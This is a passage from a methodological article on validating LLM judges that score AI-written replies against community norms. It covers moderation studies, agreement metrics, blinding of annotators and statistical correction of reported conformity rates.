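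La Cava and Tagarelli expected more detailed rules to produce stricter scores, but the correlation between the length of a server's rules and its compliance scores was close to zero (0.054). They concluded that the models' ability doesn't depend on how wordy the rules are. But they compared different servers and did not reword any server's rules, so the result can't show what would happen if a moderator expanded "be civil" into a paragraph. Servers with long rules may also attract different posts. La Cava and Tagarelli also observed that models struggled when the only rule was something like "be good", and tended to recommend generally accepted good behavior that might not suit the server, so what a rule specifies may still matter.

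Mastodon doesn't publish past moderation decisions, so the researchers asked 30 experts to assess 30 posts each. The experts chose the best of the six models' answers and rated only that one, typically above 4 out of 5. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well any single model performs on an average post.

Scores preserve differences in severity that a yes-or-no label loses, such as the difference between a slightly condescending reply and a threat. There is also some evidence that people and models agree better when they use scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found the best agreement on one from 0 to 5. Adding categories doesn't necessarily make a judge much less consistent. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, splitting "not satisfied" into two categories reduced the average agreement between nine LLM judgments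 only from 94.1% to 92.3%.

A conformity rate still needs a cutoff. On the Mastodon scale, 3 means "reasonably compliant". If the cactus reply gets a 3, it conforms under a cutoff of 3 but not under a cutoff of 4. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers apply either cutoff.

### One norm or the whole list

Each opioid-recovery judge considered one norm, so every norm has its own conformity rate. But the judges' errors accumulate when their verdicts are combined to estimate how many replies follow all the norms. Suppose each judge wrongly fails 5% of the replies that follow its norm, and the judges' errors are independent. With 7 norms, about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷) of the replies that follow every norm would still fail at least one check. With 21 norms, about 66% would.

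False alarms of this kind may partly explain a result that Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) report in *Asking For It*. They took an earlier model that gives a yes-or-no judgment on a single rule and ran it on every rule of each community in turn. On Reddit data, its F1 for recognizing acceptable comments was 0.53, compared with 0.86 for their own small model, which scores all the rules and selects the best match. The comparison puts the older model at some disadvantage, because they ran it without the conversation and could not recover all the subreddits' rules.

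When a judge has to pick a single rule, it can miss a violation of another. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave models a Reddit comment with all of the subreddit's rules and asked which one it broke, if any. One comment in r/santamonica accused another member of working for a developer and called someone a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, which counted as wrong because the moderators had cited a separate rule against calling people paid shills. A researcher who computed a conformity rate for civility from the moderators' choices would count this comment as civil, even though it is plainly uncivil.

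Overall, GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% it would have scored by always answering "no rules broken". OpenAI has released stronger models since, but they would still have to choose one rule when two apply.

A judge can instead give a separate verdict on each criterion within one answer. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a study of corporate AI, a judge that chose the better of two answers agreed with people at a kappa of 0.49 on content generation. When it first graded both answers on a list of criteria, kappa rose to 0.79. For "be civil", the list might include insults, profanity, dismissive commands and condescension. The cactus reply would probably fail only on condescension, and the researcher would then have to decide whether one failure is enough to count the reply as uncivil.

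Long lists also run into practical limits. Giving open models ten examples for each of ten labels would have made the prompts too long, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) split the labels into three groups and queried the model once per group.

### Does the norm apply at all?

A judge given a named norm will label a reply even when the norm hardly applies to it, which is why the opioid study's 5% rate for citing sources is so hard to interpret. *Cultural Compass* (2026) adds a step in which a model first picks out the norms relevant to what the user asked, then checks the AI's response against those. The rate then covers only the cases in which the norm matters, but any norm missed in the first step goes unchecked.

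*Cultural Compass* also separates norms for the AI's own manner from norms that its advice might lead the user to break. For example, an AI can politely help a member write a nasty message to a neighbor, so the instructions have to specify whether the AI's manner or the resulting message counts. Some tests, such as *LoSoNA* (2026), instead fix one norm for each conversation and judge the reply only against that norm.

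### With or without the thread

The cactus reply would read differently if the person had written "be brutal, what am I doing wrong?". In r/RoastMe, members post pictures of themselves to be insulted, so the community welcomes insults. A judge that sees only the reply can't take the person's request or the community into account.

Context helped surprisingly little in practice. Kachwala and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each comment with its subreddit's description and rules, then added more of the surrounding context step by step.

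| What GPT-5.2 saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 55.0% |
| + preceding discussion | 56.2% |
| + original post | 57.3% |
| + labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% |
| + images | 57.6% |

Adding context mainly reduced how often GPT-5.2 flagged acceptable comments as violations. The model recognized 69% of acceptable comments without context and 73% with full context, while the share of violations it recognized rose only from 41% to 43%. Context may be more useful in studies of AI-written replies to people asking for help, because a norm such as matching support to the person's needs can't be judged without the original post.

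### A general model or a trained one

Most of the judges so far are general models that follow a prompt, and small changes in the prompt's wording can unintentionally change the labels. The alternative is to train a smaller model on thousands of a community's own decisions, as Kim and colleagues did with their classifiers.

In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) present a moderation system for communities without such data. The system uses data from other forums instead. They trained seven models ("experts") on comments from seven subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/politics and r/science, and five more on kinds of violation, such as "civility and respect". For a new comment, the system weights each expert by its estimated relevance and combines their votes to remove or keep the comment. GPT-4o then writes an explanation for the moderators.

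Even how votes are combined can change a label. Suppose the system gives the civility expert a weight of 0.6 for the cactus reply and two other experts 0.25 and 0.15. If only the civility expert votes to remove the reply, a weighted vote removes it, because 0.6 is more than half, but a simple majority vote keeps it. With one of the two methods for setting weights, a single expert held more than half the weight in about 70% of cases.

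On 30 subreddits that the experts had not trained on, the best version with community experts had an F1 of 0.72, and the best with violation experts had 0.67. Prompted GPT-4o had 0.52. The community experts' performance varied more, though. In one version, their F1 ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch, while the violation experts' F1 stayed between 0.58 and 0.69. Violation experts may therefore work better for a forum that resembles none of the seven sources.

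GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might close some of the gap. The experts also had an advantage because their training data and the test came from the same collection of comments removed in 2016 and 2017. None of those comments came from a modern chatbot. AI-written replies are seldom crude, so an expert that learned to recognize incivility from crude comments may fail to flag polite condescension that the forum's members would resent.

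In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with 9 billion parameters, to apply whatever written policy it receives. They trained it on contradictory examples, which are meant to make it interpret the policy it is given instead of memorizing one. It matched or beat the leading models of the time across seven areas of harmful content. Those areas are not community norms, but a model like this could let a small forum run its own judge on one computer and revise its "be civil" rule whenever it wanted. Someone would still have to define "uncivil" in the written rule, including whether it covers remarks such as telling a person they have no idea about cacti.

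## How are a judge's labels checked against people's?

A judge may not apply a norm as people would, however carefully the norm is worded, so the judge still needs human validation. Researchers usually draw a sample of texts and choose annotators, who label the texts independently without seeing the judge's labels or where each text came from. The researchers then settle the annotators' disagreements and compare the result with the judge's labels. Many studies skip a step or two, and some of these omissions make the judge look better than it is.

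*LoSoNA*, a June 2026 test of whether AI models pick up a group chat's unwritten norms, is a good example because it includes enough numbers to work out the judge's errors.

### Hidden norms in a group chat

Each scenario is an invented chat of 20 to 34 messages, in which members follow a norm two or three times without stating it. In one workplace chat, whenever someone asks a basic how-to question, a colleague points to a document instead of answering. In the last message, someone asks which category an education stipend belongs to, and the model has to write the next message. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm by pointing to the HR wiki. Qwen2.5-72B named the category, which would be helpful in most workplaces but broke the norm in this one.

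The researchers kept 38 scenarios covering 22 norms. They rejected any scenario in which an earlier Gemini model followed the norm without having seen the other members do so. Low scores are therefore partly by design and don't show how often models break norms in ordinary chats.

Eight models answered each scenario three times under each of four prompts, which gave 3,648 responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged them all. It received the conversation, the norm, one compliant and one noncompliant example, and the response, and it returned a yes-or-no verdict with its reasoning. A model passed a scenario if the judge accepted at least two of its three responses. Here are the pass rates for an ordinary prompt and for one that mentioned that the chat might contain a norm.

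| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt mentioning a possible norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The hint helped two models a lot and the others a little or not at all. The percentages are rough because there were only 38 scenarios. The 95% interval for Gemini's 84.2% runs from 71% to 95%. Gemini's top score was also a concern because Gemini graded its own responses, so the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts by hand.

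### Drawing the sample

*LoSoNA* drew 100 responses at random from the full set. Examples picked by hand are likely to be clear ones, on which almost any judge does well. A random sample can be checked quickly by comparing the judge's conformity rate in it with the overall rate. The *LoSoNA* judge accepted 29% of the sample and about 36% of all responses, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

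Random sampling works well here because both labels are common, but not when violations are rare, as with self-promotion in the opioid-recovery study. Suppose the gardening forum's judge passes 9,800 of 10,000 replies and fails 200. A random sample of 100 would include about two failures, so the researchers draw 50 replies from each group. The panel of members agrees with 45 of the 50 passes and 30 of the 50 failures.

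The panel found 35 violations in this sample and the judge caught 30 of them, so its specificity is 0.86 within the sample but only about 0.11 on the full set. The 5 violations that the judge passed stand for 980 in the full set (10% of 9,800), while the 30 that it failed stand for only 120 (60% of 200), which means it caught about 120 of 1,100. Researchers who oversample a rare label have to weight the results back to the full set's proportions, or they can badly overrate the judge.

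The sample that people label should also include text from every system the judge will label. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, validated its judge on 198 outputs, all from GPT-4o mini. The judge may do better or worse on another model's answers if they are longer or more guarded.

Researchers need to test a prompt on different texts from the ones they used to choose it. If someone tries twenty prompts on the same 100 texts and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels patterns in the reasoning of language models, used 21 human-labeled examples to compare judges and prompts and kept 86 for the final test. The researchers also dropped two labels on which the judge's kappa stayed below 0.3, which seems better than publishing rates for them.

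### Choosing the annotators

Members or moderators of a real community are the obvious people to check a judge's labels. The groups in *LoSoNA* are invented, so the researchers did the audit themselves. Agreement therefore means that the judge applies the norms much as the people who built the test do.

Annotators usually need practice. Under the protocol in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of original and edited texts, three annotators who know the subject first label a shared training set and discuss it. The researchers then discard those labels, because they are no longer independent after the discussion and would exaggerate how well the annotators agree. When labeling the real pairs, annotators can also answer "cannot tell", which is more informative than a forced guess.

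Human annotators and an LLM judge should have the same information. Otherwise, they may disagree only because one had more. In *The Culture Within*, annotators and judges both received the country, the documented norm, any related values, the situation, the question and the response, and chose among the same three labels.

### Hiding the judge's label and the model's name

Annotators who know what the judge decided will probably agree with it more than they otherwise would, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes Tversky and Kahneman's finding that an initial value pulls people's numerical estimates toward it, even when the value is uninformative. The paper also finds that earlier scores make LLM judges less independent. A judge's label is a stronger anchor than a random number because it often comes with a plausible explanation.

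*RobustMAD* (2026), a test of AI assistants that detect anomalies, shows why researchers skip blind scoring. Five experts saw the judge's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and marked whether they agreed. The researchers acknowledge that blind scoring minimizes anchoring, but they considered it too laborious with five related scores per answer. They tried to limit anchoring by choosing experts who hadn't helped prepare the questions. Those experts could still be influenced by seeing the judge's score, so the agreement rate is best treated as an upper estimate. A smaller sample scored blind would probably have been more useful.

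Annotators also shouldn't know which model wrote a text or under what experimental condition. A person who expects a leading model to do well may judge its borderline replies leniently, and the validation would then favor a judge with the same bias. Similarly, an annotator who knew that a model had received a hint about a hidden norm might look harder for signs that it had followed one.

*LoSoNA* doesn't mention whether the person doing the audit could see the judge's verdict or the model's name. If they could, the real agreement may be lower than the published figure.

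### Labeling independently and settling disagreements

At least two people should label each text, or a good part of the sample, without seeing each other's answers. With only one human label per text, it's impossible to tell whether disagreements come from a poor judge or an unclear norm. Agreement of 85% between the judge and one person is excellent if two people agree 80% of the time, but disappointing if they agree 98% of the time. The *LoSoNA* audit compares the judge with a single "human auditor", so it doesn't measure how often people agree with each other.

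Researchers should calculate the agreement between people's labels before resolving any differences. They can then take a majority vote, as in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, or ask another expert to decide, as in the opioid-recovery study. Both methods give one gold label per text. A single label makes sense if one person overlooked something or misread the definition, but much less sense if the community itself is divided over the norm.

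How researchers combine people's differing scores also affects the comparison. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but the researchers doubt that the judge was better. They had compared it with the average of three people's scores, which smooths out individual quirks, but had compared the people with each other individually. A fair comparison would compare the judge with individual annotators too.

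### The audit, cell by cell

In the *LoSoNA* audit, the judge and the auditor agreed on 85 of the 100 responses. They both marked 26 as compliant and 59 as noncompliant. The judge marked 3 responses as compliant that the auditor marked as noncompliant (false positives), and 12 as noncompliant that the auditor marked as compliant (false negatives). In total, the judge marked 29 responses as compliant and the auditor marked 38.

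| | Auditor: complies | Auditor: breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: complies | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| Judge: breaches | 12 | 59 | 71 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Precision is 26 / 29, or 0.90. Specificity is 59 / 62, or 0.95, so the judge caught nearly all the breaches. But sensitivity is only 26 / 38, or 0.68, so the judge rejected almost a third of the responses that the auditor accepted. The agreement expected by chance is 0.29 × 0.38 + 0.71 × 0.62 = 0.55, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.67.

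This judge is too strict, so the published pass rates are probably too low, though working out by how much takes a further calculation. This judge and the gardening judge in the first section have similar raw agreement, at 85% and 82%, even though the gardening judge was too lenient.

The judge's instructions may explain some of the strictness. Under them, any extra material containing a feature the norm bans, such as sympathy or apology, is a breach. In one chat, members respond to bad exam results with practical questions, never comfort. The judge failed a response that opened with "That's rough, Elena" and went on to mention a possible glitch. A person might have let "That's rough" pass. The researchers didn't publish the 12 false negatives, so this explanation is a guess.

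The sensitivity estimate is based on only 38 responses, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.81. The sample is too small to break down by model or norm, since it contains about 12 responses from each model and fewer than five for each norm. We therefore can't tell from it whether the judge was more lenient with Gemini than with the other models.

### Why a second judge isn't enough

To address that worry, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score all the responses again. They report that it agreed with the Gemini judge at a "high" rate, without giving a number, and that the main pattern stayed the same. This is useful evidence because if Gemini's 84% had come only from the Gemini judge favoring its own responses, a judge from another company should have scored Gemini's responses much lower.

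But two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Both may have learned from similar text, and both receive the same instructions. If the sentence about banned features made Gemini too strict, it could easily have done the same to Claude. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that if a model supplies the reference labels, a judge with the same blind spot will score well on the cases both get wrong.

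In *The Culture Within*, two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 but with people at only 0.72 and 0.73. Both judges were too strict. They accepted 49% and 50% of responses as fitting the cultural norm, while people accepted 59%. Comparing the judges only with each other would have revealed almost none of this disagreement with people.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case. It tests chatbots against a code of conduct that includes a rule against flattering people. Three judges from different companies labeled the same responses for flattery, and the kappas between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. Their kappas with human annotators were between 0.33 and 0.44, although the annotators agreed with each other at 0.76. The figures involving annotators come from only 20 responses, so they are imprecise, but the gap is large. The judges apparently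 applied similar standards for flattery, which differed from people's.

### Three other validations

The table sets *LoSoNA* beside three other studies from 2026. I have calculated nothing in it except the first kappa.

| Study | Sample | Blinding | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LoSoNA* | 100 responses, one label each | Not described | 0.67 | None |
| *The Culture Within* | 65 responses, 105 labels | Judge's label, condition and model hidden | 0.72 and 0.73 | Not reported |
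| Huang and colleagues | 90 responses, two labels each | Independent labels, otherwise not described | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 320 responses, 100 of them labeled twice | Second annotator saw neither the first one's labels nor the judge's | 0.52 | 0.54 |

*The Culture Within* has the best blinding but the smallest sample. Three annotators each labeled the same 20 responses, and one annotator labeled each of the other 45. The 20 shared responses account for 60 of the 105 labels, so the kappas are less certain than they would be if every label came from a different response. The published percentages imply that the first judge agreed with 49 of people's 62 acceptances and 41 of their 43 rejections, a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge was therefore stricter than people, though less so than in *LoSoNA*.

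Huang and colleagues provide the most useful baseline, the agreement between human annotators. Six annotators from their research group worked in three pairs, and each pair labeled 30 responses. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with individual annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But its kappa was 0.43 with one annotator and 0.86 with another, so a study with a single annotator could have found either moderate or very strong agreement.

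The pooled figure also doesn't show how much agreement varies between rules. In a second round, with 20 responses for each of nine rules, the judge's kappa was 0.95 for spotting invented personal details but 0.42 for spotting undue deference to the user. Anyone who wants to publish a separate rate for each norm needs to validate the judge on each one, preferably with more than 20 texts per norm.

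Labels with similar kappas can contain different errors, as the last study in the table shows. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots do when a user tells them they are wrong. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. The judge's kappa with the first annotator was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two annotators, so the judge looks about as good as a person.

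The two people agreed on 69 of the 100 replies they both labeled, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69. These were presumably the easier replies, so the judge was failing on cases that people found fairly clear. It had most of its difficulty with the degree of revision. When Alnasser and colleagues reduced the four labels to two, keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched the agreed label 85% of the time.

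These figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the judge had agreed with the first annotator on all 31 disputed replies, it would have matched that person on 62 of the 100, compared with 71% across all 320. Perhaps the 100 replies happened to be harder than the rest. Either way, checking the judge against the texts on which people agree takes little work and can reveal a problem that isn't visible from two similar kappas.

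The four judges shouldn't be ranked by kappa, because kappa depends on how common each label is and how many labels there are. Distinguishing four kinds of response is also harder than answering yes or no.

### Could the judge replace one of the annotators?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough, which none of these figures establishes. A judge passes if it represents a group of annotators at least about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 texts.

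The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each text, it compares how many of the remaining annotators the judge agrees with and how many the left-out person agrees with. Two proportions follow:

ρ(judge) = share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the person

ρ(person) = share of texts on which the person does at least as well as the judge

Ties count toward both ρ(judge) and ρ(person). The judge beats that person if ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε lets the judge score slightly lower than the person, because a judge costs much less. The researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for multiple significance tests. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

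Suppose three members of the gardening forum, A, B and C, label 100 replies as civil or not, and the researchers set ε to 0.1.

| Person left out | Judge does better | Person does better | ρ(judge) | ρ(person) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 replies | 6 replies | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.001 |
| B | 5 replies | 6 replies | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| C | 1 reply | 6 replies | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.029 |

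The p-value for C would normally count as significant, but the correction that Calderon and colleagues recommend lowers the cutoff for the largest of three p-values to about 0.027. The judge therefore beats A and B but not C, and beating two of the three is enough to pass.

The 6 in every row results from having three annotators and two possible labels. In that setup, a person can do better than the judge only when the judge contradicts all three people, and the judge can do better only when it agrees with two people against the third. On every other reply they tie. The test therefore rewards a judge for avoiding individuals' occasional mistakes and penalizes it for rejecting labels that all three people agree on.

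The test is too easy to pass for norms that people rarely break. If only one reply in 100 promotes a product, a judge that marks every reply as compliant will contradict all three annotators at most once, and it will easily pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which is the better choice for such norms.

In their own experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, with a suitable prompt. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones don't always pass either. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used a successor to the test to evaluate 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, 35% of the model-dataset combinations passed. Choosing the best of several prompts for each combination raised this to 47%, although some may have passed by luck because the best prompt was chosen after seeing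 the results. Success depended mainly on the task.

The successor drops the original test's requirement that the same people label every text. 11 of the 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of existing tests. The successor repeatedly draws a random set of texts, takes at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then measures how much the swap changes agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. If people's agreement is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so agreement after the swap must be at least 0.67. The judge passes if it meets this standard in at least 95% of the draws.

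Because alpha accounts for chance agreement, a judge that approves every reply should be less likely to pass this version of the test. About 100 texts are often enough. But Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's agreement with one another is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to reproduce.

None of the four validations in the table has enough labels to run either test properly. Three of them have at most two labels per text, and *The Culture Within* has three labels each for only 20 responses. Studies that label thousands of responses could add a third annotator on 100 texts at modest expense. A judge that passed could still give the wrong conformity rate, since it can resemble a typical annotator and yet be consistently strict.

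### Correlation and agreement

When a judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers often report the correlation between its scores and people's. Correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it ignores a constant difference between them. If people score five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge and the people never give a reply the same score. If a reply needs at least a 3 to pass, the conformity rate is 60% by people's scores and 40% by the judge's.

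In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) measured how often good correlation comes with good agreement. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three experts scored the same answers. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 also agreed with individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, or more closely. Agreement between experts averaged a kappa of 0.80. To show how correlation can mislead, Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

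The cutoff for agreement is somewhat arbitrary. One model qualified with a kappa of 0.753 while another failed with 0.754, because the standard depends on how much the experts' kappas vary in each comparison. Checking an answer against a reference is also easier than judging a community norm, so researchers shouldn't expect forum members to reach a kappa of 0.80 with each other. Still, a study that reports only a correlation hasn't ruled out a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

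### What researchers should report

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) turn advice of this kind into a 45-question form, divided into five "cards" on the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and its evaluation. Researchers who fill it in state how they chose the criteria and whose values these reflect, which models and prompts they tried, and why they stopped adjusting them. They also give the final judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, and the date they used it, and they break the results down instead of giving only an overall figure.

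For the trial phase, Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a random sample plus difficult cases, such as texts on which annotators disagree. Difficult cases help researchers find faults in a prompt. But researchers should exclude them from the error rates, or weight them as in the gardening example, because a sample full of them makes the judge seem less accurate than it is on ordinary texts.

The cards also discourage researchers from relying on someone else's validation. Using a different model with the same prompt can change the labels substantially. Huang and colleagues refined their instructions until Claude Opus 4.6 applied them as intended. Claude then labeled 49% of responses as violating the rule against tactics that prolong a conversation. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 labeled 79% of those responses as violations, and its kappa with human annotators on this rule was only 0.18.

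Still, a team could answer all 45 questions without publishing the agreement between its annotators or the number of errors in each direction. Both take little space to report. *LoSoNA* uses only two sentences to give the figures that fill in its audit table.

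## How far can judge errors shift a reported conformity rate?

Once researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can calculate how far those errors shift the conformity rate. The shift can be large, and labeling more texts with the same judge doesn't reduce it. The opioid-recovery study covers 17,341 replies, so its margin of error from sampling is less than one percentage point. But the study reports a 65% conformity rate for one norm, and the true rate could be 40% or 80%, depending on the judge's error rates.

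### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let θ be the true conformity rate, meaning the share of texts that people would label as conforming. Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge correctly passes a share q1 of the conforming texts and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the others. On average, it therefore reports the rate

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

which is the same as

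p = θ × (q0 + q1 − 1) + 1 − q0

In the gardening forum, 80% of replies follow the norms (θ = 0.80). The judge passes 95% of those replies (q1 = 0.95) and correctly fails 30% of the others (q0 = 0.30). Correct passes therefore make up 76% of all replies and wrong passes 14%, so the reported conformity rate is 90%.

Wrong passes raise the reported rate and wrong failures lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two cancel when

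θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1)

The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when the true rate is above it. The point is 93% for the gardening judge, so this judge overstates almost any rate a forum is likely to have. It is 13% for the *LoSoNA* judge, which failed almost a third of the responses that the auditor accepted, so that judge understates almost any rate.

A judge's errors also limit the range of rates it can report. The gardening judge would report 70% if no reply conformed and 95% if every reply did. Because that range is only 25 points wide, differences between AI models appear a quarter of their true size. If one model follows the norm in 60% of its replies and another in 80%, this judge reports 85% and 90%.

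### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the gardening forum, it gives (0.90 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.25, or 80%, which is the correct rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to people's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers.

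The correction needs both error rates, which is a problem for the opioid study. Mittal and colleagues report that 65.01% of GPT-4's replies followed the norm "avoid prescriptive guidance", and that the judge's recall for this norm was 0.75. If that recall is a plain average over conforming and non-conforming replies, q1 and q0 add up to 1.5, but many pairs of values have that sum, so the two rates can't be recovered from it.

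| Sensitivity (q1) | Specificity (q0) | Corrected conformity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 40% |

If the conformity rate is 80%, GPT-4 gave prescriptive guidance in about 3,500 of the 17,341 replies, compared with about 10,400 if the rate is 40%. That difference matters because some people were asking strangers about methadone doses.

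We can't tell from the averaged scores which pair is right, or whether the judge more often passes bad replies or fails good ones, because an average over two classes stays the same if their scores are swapped. Errors like the one with the poster's 60 mg dose would make the published rate too low, but one example is little evidence of how common they are.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

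A corrected rate is only as good as the estimates of q1 and q0, and these usually come from a small calibration sample, the texts that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee and colleagues therefore give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from some small adjustments, its standard error is

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

n is the number of texts that only the judge labeled. In the calibration sample, people labeled m1 texts as conforming and m0 as non-conforming. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of its center. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration group, add about two passes and two failures to the judge's own totals, and move the center slightly. They also cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

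They tested it by simulation with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged texts and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Suppose the gardening judge labels 10,000 new replies and passes 90% of them. With the panel's 100 labels as the calibration sample, the corrected interval runs from 63% to 100%. The panel accepted 80 of its 100 replies. If those 100 are a random sample of the forum's AI-written replies, the panel's labels alone give a narrower interval, 71% to 87%, so the researchers would do better to ignore the judge.

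Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected rate can be more precise than one estimated from the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85. At 0.90, the correction is better only for true rates between 17% and 83%. Many norms, such as those against self-promotion, fall outside that range because nearly every reply follows them.

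On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the task matters as well as the model. A judge might or might not be accurate enough to help measure whether content follows community norms.

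Lee and colleagues estimate that if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of texts, an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 calibration labels, half of them for conforming texts. This case needs unusually few labels because a judge with these error rates would pass 30% of texts even if none conformed. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off. Even with this cutoff, their published formula gives a number closer to 360, so the estimate of 200 may be too low. If the same judge passed 50% of texts, the corrected rate would be 33%, and an interval 10 points wide would take almost 900 labels.

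Researchers can save some labels by dividing them unequally. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues recommend

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m1

where κ is the judge's error rate on non-conforming texts divided by its error rate on conforming ones. They estimate κ from a pilot with, for example, 10 texts of each kind. If a judge passes 90% of texts and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, κ is 4. Out of 200 labels, about 164 should then go to conforming texts and 36 to violations. This makes sense because most texts conform, so an error in q1 affects the total more.

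Nobody knows which texts conform until people have labeled them. If 5% of replies follow a norm, people would have to read about 200 random replies for the pilot alone to find 10 that do.

The correction also extends to judges that give scores. Instead of two error rates, researchers estimate how often the judge gives each score to texts with each true score, then invert that table to estimate how many texts truly have each score. In a simulation with six grades for 1,000 conference papers, the judge gave too many middle grades, including a "weak accept" to 312 papers when only 250 should have received one. The correction, using 200 calibration labels, reduced the estimate to 265. Six grades require estimating many more error rates, so researchers may have to merge rare grades first.

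### Fifty labels and a rare norm

The opioid study had 50 human labels per norm. If a judge agrees with people on 40 of 50 texts, its agreement rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Sensitivity and specificity are even less certain because each is estimated from only some of the 50 texts. If 10 of the texts are violations and the judge catches 8, the interval for its specificity (the share of violations it catches) runs from 49% to 94%.

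The published rate at which GPT-4 follows the "cite sources" norm is 5.14%. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would report about 5% even if GPT-4 never cited a source, so the published rate could consist entirely of errors. A random sample of 50 would contain only about 2.6 of the judge's passes to check.

The reported rate could also be too low. The judge marked about 16,450 replies as not citing a source. If 2% of those did cite one, correcting the errors would raise the rate by almost two percentage points. A random sample of 50 would probably include at most one of these errors.

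A better design is to sample by the judge's label, as in the gardening forum's sample of 50 passes and 50 failures. The reweighted conformity rate is then

θ = p × μ1 + (1 − p) × μ0

Here μ1 is the judge's precision, and μ0 is the share of its failures that people label as conforming.

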